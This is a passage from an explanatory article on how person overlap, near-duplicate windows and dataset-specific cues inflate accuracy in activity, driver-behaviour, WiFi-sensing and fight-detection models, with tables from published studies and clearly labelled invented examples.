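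The identity head also has to be simple. A more powerful head soon identifies people even from the altered features. Its error is then small, which leaves only a weak gradient to reverse. With λ = 2 on one part of BP4D, a single linear layer gave an F1 score of 69.6, compared with 68.9 for a three-layer head. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real movements that the network detects.)

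### Less identity, slightly better detection

Identity adversarial training reduced the probe's accuracy on BP4D from 83% to 27.9%. The next table shows its effect on F1 when no one appears in both the training and test sets.

| Dataset | People | Ordinary training | Identity adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 41 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| BP4D+ | 140 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| DISFA | 27 | 68.7 | 70.1 |

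The improvement is small compared with the change in the probe's results, so most of the identity information the probe could recover from the ordinary network apparently did little harm.

Even the small improvement is uncertain. Ning and colleagues give two baseline scores, 68.3 and 68.8, for what appears to be the same part of BP4D, and the difference is about as large as the average gain on that dataset. But setting λ to 0.5, 1 or 2 improved F1 on every dataset they tried, by 0.4 to 2.4 points on the parts tested. An improvement that consistent is unlikely to be pure chance.

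The gain could still have another cause. Penalising a network in almost any way can stop it from fitting its training data too closely, and the adversarial version also took longer to reach its best score. Repeating the training with randomly shuffled names would help to settle this. If the gain disappeared, identity would be the likely reason.

A lot of identity information could remain despite the 27.9% result, because a linear probe can miss it. Ning and colleagues found that identity heads with more layers could still recognise people from features trained to hide them. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with their filter, which could defeat one recogniser with no guarantee of defeating the next.

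### The same method for body-worn sensors

The gains are larger in a study of body-worn motion sensors. These sensors don't record faces or clothes, so any identity cue has to come from how people move or how they wear the sensors. *Embedded Inter-Subject Variability in Adversarial Learning for Inertial Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Calatrava-Nicolás, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the identity head with a discriminator that predicts whether two recordings of the same activity come from the same person. The rest of the network is trained to make the discriminator classify recordings of different people as coming from the same person.

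When the activity is matched, the discriminator can use only differences in how people perform it. The discriminator has two classes however many people are in the dataset, whereas an identity head needs another class for each new person.

The researchers trained the system on all but one person, tested it on that person, and repeated this for each person. They also tried two older kinds of discriminator in the same system. The table gives activity-recognition accuracy.

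| Dataset | People tested | Before adversarial training | Names the person | Compares any two recordings | Compares the same activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 8 | 81.8% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 87.0% |
| REALDISP | 17 | 93.7% | 94.5% | 95.1% | 97.1% |
| MHEALTH | 10 | 91.2% | 91.7% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

The first column of scores isn't an entirely fair baseline, because the adversarial stage added as many as 150 passes through the data after only 10 passes of ordinary activity training. But longer training alone probably doesn't explain the 5-point gain on PAMAP2, since the two older discriminators brought almost no improvement there. The size of that gain is uncertain because it comes from eight people whose scores varied widely.

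These results suggest that personal ways of moving can make it harder for a model to recognize activities in people it wasn't trained on. The choice of adversary also matters, since hiding identity from a head that identifies each person helped much less.

### Identifying the person on purpose

In *Revisiting Human Action Recognition*, Zunino, Cavazza and Murino (2016) argue that if people differ in how they perform an action, a system can instead identify the person first and then use a model trained only on that person's movements.

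They tested this on three collections of skeleton recordings, in which each person repeats each action several times. Each time, they trained the same kind of simple classifier on about two thirds of each person's recordings and tested it on the rest.

| Dataset | People | One model for everyone | Correct person identified | Identify first, then personal model | Personal model, person known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
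| MSR-Action3D | 10 | 77.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| MSRC-Kinect12 | 30 | 98.6% | 85.2% | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| HDM-05 | 5 | 96.3% | 85.7% | 97.0% | 99.0% |

When the system was given the person's identity, a personal model beat the shared model on all three datasets, despite having far fewer training examples. The largest gain, on MSR-Action3D, may be slightly inflated because the personal models left out actions that a person had performed only once, so some had fewer possible labels.

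When the system had to identify the person itself, the advantage remained large on MSR-Action3D, nearly vanished on HDM-05 and became a small loss on MSRC-Kinect12. If personal models are equally accurate for everyone, the figures imply that when the system picked the wrong person, that person's model still recognized the action correctly in roughly 70–85% of cases. This may be because the people it confuses tend to move alike.

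Zunino and colleagues also measured how specific the movements were to each person. For 78% of the correctly classified test recordings in MSR-Action3D, the most similar training recording came from the same person. The figures were 97% for MSRC-Kinect12 and 89% for HDM-05. All three are far higher than they would be if the people in each dataset (ten, thirty and five, respectively) were interchangeable. Some of this similarity reflects body size, because the features come from raw joint positions, but the results show how easily a shared model can classify a recording by comparing it with the same person's training recordings.

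Personal models make sense when a system has a few regular users who can each supply labelled examples, as in rehabilitation at home. They don't suit a street camera, which mostly films strangers, because the two-stage system would have to assign each stranger to one of the people in its training data. Zunino and colleagues accept that testing on new people is the right procedure for surveillance.

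Training a shared model to identify its users doesn't solve the problem of recognising strangers' activities either. Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues retrained METIER, a 2020 model that identifies both the activity and the person, and tested it on people who weren't in its training data. It scored 79.2% on PAMAP2, compared with 87.0% for their own model, which is trained to hide the person's identity. The two models differ in other ways, so their treatment of identity may not explain the whole gap.

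A personal model removes one shortcut, because its training data contains only one person and identity therefore can't predict the label. But it can make other shortcuts easier to learn. In the earlier example of Anna and Ben, a shared model had to combine person and shirt colour to predict the label, while a model trained only on video of Anna can use shirt colour alone.

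## How much accuracy is lost when the people in the test are new?

Accuracy on new people drops by about 5 percentage points on one set of phone-sensor recordings, and by more than 25 for neural networks that label drivers' behaviour or interpret WiFi signals. Some simpler models do little better than guessing. The models' recognition of individual people explains only part of the drop, because splitting the data by person usually also keeps near-identical pieces of the same recording from appearing in both the training and test data.

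### Three ways to divide the same recordings

Suppose ten people each record several minutes of walking, sitting and climbing stairs. A random split might put 80% of the examples in the training set, regardless of who recorded them. A person-disjoint split might instead assign eight people to training and two to the test. A leave-one-person-out test trains on nine people and tests on the tenth, repeats this until each person has been tested once, and averages the ten scores.

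Leaving out one person at a time uses the data well, but it requires as many training runs as there are people. Developers with many participants often hold out a group at a time instead.

The examples are rarely whole recordings. Developers usually cut each recording into short windows, and Tello, Degeler and Lazovik (2024), in *Too Good To Be True*, explain why splitting these at random inflates the score. In their experiment with PAMAP2, a dataset from motion sensors on the wrist, chest and ankle, each window lasts 5.12 seconds and starts one second after the previous one. Neighbouring windows therefore share about 80% of their readings. If 80% of windows go into training, the chance that a test window has at least one of its two immediate neighbours there is

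1 − 0.2² = 96%

A model could nearly always be right by copying the label of the most similar training window. It wouldn't need to learn what different people's walks have in common, or even what two walks by the same person have in common.

Using windows that don't overlap reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone who walks steadily for three minutes still produces many similar windows. Video frames taken a fraction of a second apart are also similar.

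Tello and colleagues list 18 studies from 2017 to 2023 that cut sensor data into windows and then split the windows at random between training and test data. One of these studies reported 99.07% accuracy on MHEALTH, another body-worn sensor dataset, and the study's published code does split the windows at random.

### Three volunteers and a WiFi signal

A WiFi receiver can measure how walls, furniture and people alter a signal. A moving body changes the signal's strength and phase, and a model can learn to identify the activity from these changes. Moshiri and colleagues published a dataset of these measurements in 2021. Three volunteers each performed seven activities (falling, standing up, sitting down, lying down, running, walking and bending) 20 times, for a total of 420 samples.

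Varga (2024), in *Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition*, found that the original test had mixed samples from all three volunteers. He rebuilt the four published models and trained each twice, once with a random split and once on the first two volunteers, with the third held out for testing.

| Model | Published accuracy | Rebuilt, random split | Rebuilt, third volunteer held out | Share of published accuracy kept |
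|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D convolutional network | 95.5% | 92.2% | 66.4% | 70% |
| 1D convolutional network | 87.4% | 86.9% | 55.0% | 63% |
| LSTM | 89.2% | 89.3% | 61.8% | 69% |
| Two-directional LSTM | 94.7% | 93.6% | 62.2% | 66% |

Varga reports that the models kept 63% to 72% of the published performance when tested on new people. The 72% matches a comparison with his own random-split scores. Compared with the published scores, the range is 63% to 70%.

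His random-split results are within about three points of the published ones, so differences in the rebuilt code can't explain the drop in accuracy. The models still scored far above the 14% expected from guessing among seven activities, so some of what they learned carried over to the third volunteer. They continued to recognise falls easily, but their accuracy on lying down dropped sharply.

Testing on one person can establish very little beyond this. The third volunteer supplied 140 samples, but they all show how one person moves. If that volunteer lies down unusually slowly, all four models lose accuracy for the same reason, so their agreement isn't four independent pieces of evidence. Varga could have held out each volunteer in turn, which would at least have shown whether the third was unusual.

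The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of people. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of *s*, the average over *n* test people has a standard error of

s / √n

With an *s* of 10 points, the standard error is about 4.5 points for a test on five people and 1.5 for a test on 45. *s* can't be estimated from a test on one person. A model trained on only two people also has little chance to learn how much people vary, an objection Little raised to similar medical comparisons. Varga's result is good evidence that the published scores don't describe performance on new people, but it gives little indication of how well a model trained on fifty people would perform on them.

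In an earlier paper, *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* (2024), Varga found an even larger drop in the performance of ImgFi, a model that converts WiFi signals into images. Its published precision, the share of its predictions of each action that are correct, was about 99.9%. When Varga tested it on people who were not in the training data, precision was 23.4% on a dataset of 16 actions and 47.4% on one of six gestures.

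The ImgFi paper doesn't describe its split. Varga inferred that it was random because only a random split gave him similar scores (99.0% and 99.5%). In his reconstruction, the data is converted to images before it is split. The first dataset has 62,415 images of 16 actions, so many of them probably come from the same recordings. Near-duplicate images in the training and test sets could therefore account for much of the fall in accuracy.

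### The same drivers in training and test

State Farm, an American insurer, released 22,424 labelled images of 26 drivers for a 2016 competition. Each image shows one of ten behaviours, such as safe driving, texting with the right hand, drinking or reaching behind. The images are frames from videos, so many are almost identical.

In *Keep Your AI-es on the Road*, Mofid, Bayrooti and Ravi (2020) first split their images at random, using 80% for training. The results looked too good to them, and they suspected this was because there were few drivers and many similar frames. They then picked five drivers at random and moved all of those drivers' images to the test set. The same type of network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs, now had an F1 score of 0.577 out of 1. Adding altered copies of the training images, including some rotated and some with blurred faces, raised the score to 0.662.

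Faces provided some useful information in this task. Blurring them in both training and test images lowered F1 from 0.577 to 0.546, perhaps because where a driver is looking helps show what they are doing.

Mofid and colleagues give no score for their random split, but two other projects used the same dataset to measure accuracy both on a random split and on new people. Griswold trained several small convolutional networks (*Spotting Distracted Drivers from a Dashboard Camera*). Collins, Hesu and colleagues compared a larger network with simpler methods (*Distracted Driver Detection*).

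| Project and model | Drivers shared | New drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Griswold, best network on new drivers | 98.6% | 65.2% |
| Griswold, another network | 99.7% | 28.8% |
| Collins and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 98.5% | 71.6% |
| Collins and colleagues, linear classifier | 99.4% | 17.4% |
| Collins and colleagues, 300 clusters | 88.6% | 10.9% |

A random split can also mislead developers about which model to choose. Of Griswold's two networks, the one that scored 99.7% was slightly more accurate than the other when the training and test data shared drivers, but less than half as accurate on new drivers.

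The last row suggests how the shared-driver scores arise. Collins and colleagues grouped the training images into 300 clusters by visual similarity and gave each cluster the most common label among its images. The 26 drivers and ten behaviours make 260 combinations, so 300 clusters allow roughly one for each combination. A test image of a known driver would then fall into the right cluster, but an image of a new driver would have no matching cluster. Accuracy on new drivers was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

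*Rethinking the Evaluation of Driver Behavior Analysis Approaches* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares leading methods under different splits of the State Farm images and a second driving dataset. The choice of split significantly affected the results, and the paper recommends holding out several drivers at a time. It also criticises papers that don't say how they divided the data, since the omission can hide inflated scores.

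Inoshita's *C-DIRA* (December 2025) still divided the State Farm images 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets that may share drivers. The highest accuracy was 99.5%, and Inoshita's own model scored 99.2%, a difference of roughly seven images in a test set of about 2,240.

The dataset does provide driver IDs, contrary to Inoshita's explanation. Mofid and colleagues describe a file that lists the driver's number beside each label, Collins and colleagues read the numbers from such a file, and Griswold split the images by driver.

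Inoshita grouped the images into 30 clusters by appearance and left out one cluster at a time, as a substitute for testing on new drivers. But a cluster may correspond to a posture or a camera position rather than a driver, and one driver's images may be spread over several clusters, so a driver in the left-out cluster could still appear in the training data. Inoshita acknowledges that the clusters may not match the real sources of variation.

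The overlap also weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Inoshita trained the model to hide which cluster an image came from, much like identity adversarial training. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98.7%. Inoshita takes the drop as evidence that the step helps with unseen drivers, but the test set may contain drivers from the training set, so the result can't establish this.

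Developers sometimes keep a flawed split so they can compare their results with earlier ones. *Real-Time Driver State Monitoring Using a CNN Based Spatio-Temporal Approach* (2019) notes that another driver dataset has the same drivers in its training and test sets, but uses that split because the best earlier results did. Other developers do separate drivers. Ahsani and Khalaj (2025), in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware*, used about 800,000 images and kept the test set's drivers and vehicles out of training.

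### Body-worn sensors

The losses are often smaller with body-worn sensors. Tello and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Wang, Zhu and colleagues on MotionSense, a dataset of recordings from phone sensors. The F1 score was 99.35 out of 100 when the researchers split the data at random, and 92.10 when no one's data appeared in both the training and test sets.

The 7-point drop increased the gap from a perfect score about twelvefold, from 0.65 to 7.90 points. The loss was smaller in the phone data from Saeb and colleagues, about 5 points. In either case, a developer who expects one mistake in a hundred would badly underestimate the errors.

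Tello and colleagues also ran three comparisons of their own. For PAMAP2 and MHEALTH, they trained a graph network with a random split and then with two people held out. The third dataset, Milan, comes from motion, door and temperature sensors in a home. For Milan, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and held out whole days instead of people. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged across activities.

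| Dataset | What the stricter split separates | Random split | Stricter split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | Days | 93.5% | 55.6% |
| PAMAP2 | People | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| MHEALTH | People | 98.0% | 81.6% |

The paper reports identical accuracy and F1 scores for PAMAP2 and MHEALTH under the stricter split, to two decimal places. This may be a copying error, especially as the two models differed greatly on individual activities. The PAMAP2 model recognised standing 68% of the time, but the MHEALTH model did so only 39% of the time. The size of at least one of the two losses is therefore uncertain.

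Milan had the largest loss, 38 points, which a change of people can hardly explain because every day's data came from the same home. Each window contained 30 sensor events and started one event after the previous window, so neighbouring windows shared 29 events. The model recognised the taking of morning and evening medicines at least 88% of the time under the random split, but less than 10% of the time on new days.

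### Three explanations for the same gap

A lower score on new people can come from at least three sources:

- **Near-duplicates.** The random split puts almost the same window or frame in training and test, and the stricter split removes this advantage.
- **Recognising the person.** The model has learned which labels go with a particular person, or how that person looks during each activity.
- **Real differences in movement.** New people perform the activity in ways that the training data didn't cover, so even a model that relied only on movement would make more mistakes.

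Tello and colleagues argue that researchers often overlook near-duplicates. Several of the studies they reviewed tested models both ways, found lower scores on new people and attributed the whole drop to differences in how people perform the same activities. The Milan result supports this criticism, because a large gap can appear without new people.

Near-duplicates may not have caused the entire gap, though. People's habits change from day to day, so a model trained on some days may be less accurate on others even if no windows overlap. The PAMAP2 and MHEALTH comparisons are even less informative, because holding out people removes near-duplicates and personal cues at the same time.

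Varga attributes the losses on WiFi data to features of individuals, but his comparisons have the same limitation. Each of the 420 samples in the three-volunteer dataset is a separate performance, so overlapping windows are less likely to explain the result on that dataset than the ImgFi result. But a volunteer's 20 falls may have been recorded within minutes of each other, with the furniture and equipment in the same positions.

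Griswold's project suggests that part of the loss on new people comes from training on too few people, though the evidence is a single comparison. He submitted predictions from two copies of his best network to the competition, whose test set had drivers who didn't appear in the labelled images. The copies were trained on almost the same number of images, but one was trained on all 26 drivers and the other only on the drivers left after his person-disjoint split. The copy trained on more drivers did almost 10% better on the competition's test, even though its validation score had been far too high.

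The train-test split that gives the most misleading score doesn't necessarily produce the worst model. Developers can measure performance with some people held out, then train the final version on everyone's data.

### A three-part test

Adding a middle condition to the usual comparison helps to separate the explanations. It requires at least two recording sessions per person, on different days and in different clothes:

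1. Train one model on the first sessions of most of the people, but keep back some randomly chosen windows.
2. Test it on those windows. This is the same-recording score, *R*.
3. Test it on the second sessions of the same people. This is the new-session score, *S*.
4. Test it on the second sessions of people who were never in the training data. This is the new-person score, *N*.

The total loss then divides into two parts:

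R − N = (R − S) + (S − N)

The first part is the loss from changing the session, and the second is the further loss from changing the person. All three scores come from one trained model, so differences in the amount of training data can't affect the result. Repeating the procedure with different people held out guards against an unusually easy or difficult group.

The scores in this table are invented.

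| Invented model | Same recording (*R*) | Same person, another session (*S*) | New person (*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98% | 72% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 98% | 94% | 70% |

Both models lose 28 points between a random split and a person-disjoint split, so those two scores alone would not distinguish them. The middle score, from familiar people on another day, separates the effect of the session from the effect of the person. Model 1 loses 26 points when the session changes and only 2 more when the person does, so it depends on something specific to the recording. Model 2 loses 4 points with the session and 24 more with the person, so it depends on which people were in its training data.

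Model 1's 26 points may not all come from near-duplicates. If Anna from the earlier example wears a new colour in her next session, a model that memorised her shirts will fail, and the loss will count towards *R* − *S* even though the shirts were a cue to her identity. The basketball networks that failed when players changed jerseys would show the same pattern. Holding out the last minute of each recording instead of scattered windows would help separate the two effects, because it removes nearly all the overlap but leaves the shirt unchanged.

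Model 2's 24-point loss is also ambiguous, because the model may be recognising people or the new people may move differently. Testing two versions of the model on the same clips can partly separate these explanations. The developers train one version without any clips of Anna, and another with clips of her other activities but none of her fights. They then test both on her fights.

Suppose the version that has never seen Anna recognises 70% of her fights and the other version recognises 45% (again, invented scores). Anna's way of fighting can't explain the difference, because both versions are tested on the same clips. A lack of training data can't explain it either, because the second version had more. The second version has apparently learned to associate Anna with not fighting. If both versions score 70%, there is no sign of such a link, and unfamiliar movement becomes a more likely explanation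 for the loss on new people.

This comparison would still not detect a model that memorises how each person looks while fighting, since neither version was trained on examples of Anna fighting. It also needs many people and activities, because one person's result could be due to chance.

*DriveDNA* (2026), a dataset for identifying drivers by their driving style, comes close to the three-part design. It trains models on 212 drivers and tests them on 45 others. For a separate group of 53 drivers, a model receives a few examples of each person and must recognise that person in a different drive, so it can't succeed by matching two pieces of the same recording. Other tests compare different drivers in the same model of car or follow one driver across several vehicles.

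*DriveDNA* also measures how well a classifier can predict the vehicle, the drive and the driving conditions from a model's features. The tests that change the vehicle but keep the same driver give more direct evidence of whether the model's answers depend on such cues.

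## Do fight detectors recognise fighting?

A fight detector is an action classifier with two labels, fight and no fight. On the oldest datasets, networks label nearly every clip correctly from a single frame, so a high score there is poor evidence that a detector recognises fighting. Detectors do worse on surveillance footage. Detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another often label only about two thirds of the clips correctly, while guessing would get half right.

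### Where the fights and the other clips came from

Real fights are rare, so researchers mostly take fight clips from films, sports broadcasts and YouTube. The clips without fights often come from other sources, so any visible difference between the sources can predict the label.

The last column of this table names a static cue that could separate the classes in each collection. "Documented" means researchers have described the difference, and "inferred" means it is a guess based on how the collection was made.

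| Collection | Violent clips | Other clips | Possible static cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey Fight | 500 from ice hockey games | 500 from ice hockey games | Close-up view of fights (documented) |
| Movies Fight | 100, mostly from films | 100 from other kinds of footage | Colour (documented) |
| Surveillance Camera Fight | 150 from YouTube | 150 from YouTube and research datasets | Camera and image quality (inferred) |
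| CCTV-Fights | 2,414 fights in 1,000 YouTube videos | The rest of the same videos | Bystanders, people on the ground (inferred) |
| RWF-2000 | 1,000 from surveillance cameras | 1,000 from surveillance cameras | Weapons, blood or fire (inferred) |
| Real-Life Violence Situations | 1,000 from YouTube | 1,000 from YouTube | Setting, such as a street or sports ground (inferred) |
| SCVD | CCTV-style footage | CCTV-style footage | Location or camera (inferred) |

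The cue in Hockey Fight is the size of the players in the picture. Aktı, Ofli and colleagues (2021), in *Fight Detection from Still Images in the Wild*, point out that the broadcasters filmed ordinary play from a distance and zoomed in when players fought. Kollias, Senadeera and colleagues (2025), in *DVD*, object that the players nearly always wear the same sports clothing, and Aktı, Tataroğlu and Ekenel (2020), in *Vision-based Fight Detection from Surveillance Cameras*, say that the background hardly changes. This sameness leaves a model unprepared for other places, but it can't help the model tell fights from ordinary play, because the clothes and ice look the same in both.

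Descriptions of Movies Fight differ on where its clips came from. According to *Learning to Detect Violent Videos using Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory* (2017) and *Violence Detection in Videos* (2021), the fights come from films and the other clips from public action-recognition datasets. Aktı, Tataroğlu and Ekenel instead mention football games among the clips without fights, while the 2021 paper also lists football and boxing among the sources of the fights. In every description, the two classes come from different kinds of footage, and the 2021 paper notes that even the colours seem to separate them.

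Aktı and colleagues took most of the footage in the Surveillance Camera Fight dataset from YouTube, but they took some of the clips without fights from CamNet and Synopsis, two existing surveillance datasets. A model could therefore learn that footage from those cameras never contains a fight.

CCTV-Fights avoids this problem because fights and ordinary moments come from the same videos. ROSE Lab's *NTU CCTV-Fights Dataset* describes 280 videos from fixed cameras and 720 from other sources, mainly phones, with the start and end of every fight marked. A detector can rarely identify a fight from the location alone, though it might from a gathering crowd or someone lying on the ground. But every video contains a fight, so the dataset can't be used to measure how often a detector would raise a false alarm on an uneventful day.

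To build *RWF-2000*, Cheng, Cai and Li (2019) searched YouTube in several languages for terms such as "real fights" and "violence under surveillance", then cut about 1,000 surveillance videos into 2,000 five-second clips. Using only surveillance footage removes the contrast between film and ordinary video. But the researchers accepted any activity they judged violent, including robbery, shooting and explosions, so a model could infer the label from a gun or flames in a single frame.

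Real-Life Violence Situations mixes surveillance footage, films and other recordings, so the kind of camera and the setting may differ between classes. Less is known about SCVD. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (Coşkun, Çolhak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as CCTV-style smart-city footage. A model trained on SCVD might use location as a cue, because a fixed camera always films the same background, but this is a guess.

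### One frame is often enough

Aktı and colleagues tested how well a model could do without movement by taking one random frame from each clip and giving it the clip's label. They trained two image networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), on the frames from four fifths of the clips and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every clip had been used for testing once. The last column gives the best result they list for a method that uses the video.

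| Collection | ResNet-50, one frame | ViT, one frame | Best video method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hockey Fight | 99% | 98% | 99.6% |
| Movies Fight | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Crowd Violence | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Surveillance Camera Fight | 76.6% | 84.6% | 92% |

A model gains almost nothing from using movement on the first three collections. Researchers have largely accepted this for the two oldest. *Detection of Fights in Videos* (2022) calls Hockey Fight and Movies Fight easy tasks, and Kollias and colleagues left both out of a comparison because an ordinary network had already reached 100%. Crowd Violence contains 246 clips of crowds, many of them at football matches.

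The networks may have relied on posture instead of the zoom or the colours, because a still image of a fight also shows raised fists and people grappling. The 2021 paper provides some evidence that such postures are enough. Its own collection, Social Media Fight Images, has 5,691 images, mostly from Twitter. The images without fights include dancing, sport and blurred crowds, and many were chosen because an early version of the classifier had mistaken them for fights. The ViT still reached 95.5%, so a model can evidently recognise many fights from a still image even when the other images are deliberately confusing. However, the Hockey Fight score doesn't show whether the model recognised the fists or the close-up.

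Movement seems to matter more on surveillance footage. The best video method beat the ViT by about 7 points on Surveillance Camera Fight, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

Cheng and colleagues trained I3D networks on either colour video or optical flow alone. The flow network scored 84.0% on Hockey Fight and 75.5% on RWF-2000, so the movement in these clips helps to predict the label. The colour network scored 98.5% and 85.75%. Colour video also contains the movement, so the gap doesn't measure how much the colour network relied on appearance. Using flow doesn't entirely remove the zoom shortcut either, because a close-up makes every movement cover more pixels.

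### From one collection to another

Testing a network on a second collection can expose its reliance on a cue like the zoom if that collection doesn't share the cue. Aktı and colleagues tested each of their single-frame networks on the four collections it wasn't trained on. The network trained on Surveillance Camera Fight averaged 74.3%, and the one trained on Social Media Fight Images averaged 72.2%. The networks trained on Hockey Fight, Movies Fight and Crowd Violence did much worse, averaging 60.7%, 56.7% and 48.3% respectively. The paper's summary figure of around 70% therefore applies only to the networks trained on the two most varied collections.

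The most telling result is the Crowd Violence network's 32% accuracy on Movies Fight. Blurry footage, an unfamiliar type of fight, or labelling every clip a fight would only push accuracy down towards 50%. To fall well below that, a network has to use a cue that goes with fights in one collection and with their absence in the other, as when the man in the red jacket switches roles. Guessing on 200 test clips would produce a score this low far less than once in a thousand tries. It is unknown which cue the network used.

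In their 2026 study, Coşkun and colleagues gave their networks video instead of single frames. MobileNetV2, a small image network pretrained on photographs, processed 16 frames from each clip, and one of three add-on networks combined the results over time. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three versions.

| Trained on | Tested on SCVD | Tested on RWF-2000 | Tested on Real-Life Violence |
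|---|---|---|---|
| SCVD | 99% | 64–67% | 63–70% |
| RWF-2000 | 66–68% | 79–83% | 66–72% |
| Real-Life Violence | 58–63% | 60–62% | 96–97% |
| SCVD and Real-Life Violence | 98% on both together | 67–68% | see first column |
| All three | 98–99% | 81–83% | 96–98% |

The networks trained on SCVD lost about a third of their accuracy when tested on RWF-2000. Adding Real-Life Violence to the training data barely helped, even though it included more places, people and cameras. Adding RWF-2000 to SCVD did help when the networks were tested on Real-Life Violence, where they reached 77–79%.

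Training on all three collections gave the networks high scores overall, but the clips from SCVD and Real-Life Violence apparently didn't improve performance on RWF-2000. The strongest version scored 82.8% on RWF-2000 whether it was trained on all three collections or on RWF-2000 alone.

### Why a drop does not prove a shortcut

These results are what one would expect if the networks had learned each collection's own static cues. But part of the drop has a simpler explanation, which is that RWF-2000 is harder. Even the network trained on RWF-2000 itself gets only 82.8% right. For the same version of the network trained on SCVD, the fall from 99.4% to 63.6% divides into two parts:

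(99.4 − 82.8) + (82.8 − 63.6) = 16.6 + 19.2 = 35.8 points

Roughly, the first part reflects how hard the test clips are, and the second part reflects the change of training data. Only the second part could come from shortcuts that fail to transfer.

Some of the loss in accuracy may also come from the cut-off that turns a score into a label. If a new camera produces grainier pictures, the network might give every clip a higher score for violence. It might then label them all as fights and be right half the time, while still scoring the real fights highest. Coşkun and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violent clip scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On Real-Life Violence, the network trained on SCVD had only 62.7% accuracy but a ROC-AUC of 0.843, so it ranked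 the clips much better than its accuracy suggests. Its ROC-AUC on RWF-2000 was 0.711, compared with 0.890 for the network trained on RWF-2000, so a new cut-off would not remove the whole loss.

Collections also differ in camera height, lighting, video compression and labelling rules. Heavy compression can smear a fast punch into a few blocks, which would hurt a model that relied entirely on movement. Labelling rules matter because RWF-2000 counts robberies and explosions as violence. If 30% of its violent clips contained no fight (an invented figure), a model that recognised fights perfectly would mislabel 15% of the balanced test set and score 85%.

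The scores within a collection may also be too high. Coşkun and colleagues tested on 297 clips from RWF-2000, while the official test set has 400, so they evidently made their own split. If clips from one recording ended up in both training and test sets, the near-duplicates would raise scores on the familiar collection and widen the gap between it and unfamiliar ones.

A good cross-dataset score doesn't prove that a model recognises fighting. The single-frame network trained on Surveillance Camera Fight scored 81.4% on Crowd Violence, so it must have used static cues that work in both datasets. Those cues may have been people's postures, but they could also have been something unrelated to fighting that happens to accompany it in both datasets.

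### Taking both kinds of clip from the same video

In *Weakly Supervised Two-Stage Training Scheme for Deep Video Fight Detection Model*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tried to remove the difference in background when they built the VFD-2000 dataset. They searched YouTube for fights in 20 kinds of place, such as streets, beaches and restaurants, and collected 200 videos. They used software to cut the videos wherever the scene changed, then discarded poor clips and labelled the rest by hand, leaving 1,296 clips with fights and 1,194 without.

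Most of the clips without fights show the moments before or after a fight in the same video. If a man in a red jacket fights outside a bar, the training data will probably also show the same man, jacket and bar without a fight, so none of the three predicts the label by itself.

Models score much lower on VFD-2000. On its short clips, which last up to about three seconds, the best of three models reached 79.8%. Another, a violence-detection method by Kang and colleagues, scored 73.4%, although Aktı and colleagues list its scores as 99.6% on Hockey Fight and 92% on Surveillance Camera Fight. The VFD-2000 scores are consistent with a test set of 188 clips, which would give each a margin of error of several points, but even the drop of almost 20 points from Surveillance Camera Fight is too large to be sampling error.

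Qi and colleagues compared results for longer videos on VFD-2000 and UBI-Fights. In UBI-Fights, 216 videos contain a fight and 784 show ordinary daily life. Their own detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.931 on UBI-Fights and 0.627 on VFD-2000. An earlier method, RTFM, fell from 0.904 to 0.612. Both detectors separate fights from unrelated footage well, but they do only a little better than guessing on VFD-2000, where most of the non-fight footage shows the same scene as the fight.

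The way these detectors learn may explain part of this. During training they know only whether a whole video contains a fight, not when it happens. The detector divides each video into segments and gives every segment a score. If *Sᵃ* are the scores for a video with a fight, *Sⁿ* those for a video without one, and *d* is a measure of the distance between the two sets, the main quantity to minimise is

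L = max(0, ε − d(Sⁿ, Sᵃ))

This penalty disappears once the two videos are at least ε apart. It doesn't require the high scores to fall on the fight itself, so a detector could satisfy it by responding to the bar's neon sign instead of a punch, if the sign appeared only in the video with the fight. Qi and colleagues observed that their detector's scores stayed high throughout the UBI-Fights videos with fights, including the parts without fighting. They attribute this to a second term in the training objective that discourages sudden changes in score. That is reasonable, but a detector that recognised the place would produce the same pattern.

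A model could still use several shortcuts on VFD-2000. People tend to stand apart before a fight, and afterwards someone may be on the ground with others bending over them, so a single frame might often show whether a clip comes from before, during or after the fight. The person filming may also step closer once the fight begins. A single-frame test like the one on Hockey Fight would measure this, but Qi and colleagues did not run one.

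On average, each of the 200 videos also supplied more than twelve clips. Qi and colleagues kept the ratio of vertical to horizontal video the same in the training and test sets, but they don't mention keeping all the clips from one video in the same set. If the same people appear in both sets, a model could still memorise how each person looks in the fighting and non-fighting clips, as in the example of Anna and Ben's shirts.

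VFD-2000 deliberately keeps ambiguous clips, such as people throwing punches that don't land, running at each other without touching, or being pulled away once the fight is over. These clips could explain some of the lower accuracy, so it doesn't necessarily mean that earlier models relied on backgrounds. Without a score for human viewers, it is hard to say how much of the remaining 20% error is avoidable.

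### What counts as a fight?

In *CUE-Net*, Senadeera, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined each of their detector's mistakes. CUE-Net first finds the people in a video and, if there are at least two, crops the picture to the area containing them all. It scored 94% on the official RWF-2000 test set of 400 clips. The researchers count 24 errors but list 15 false alarms and 8 missed cases of violence, which total 23.

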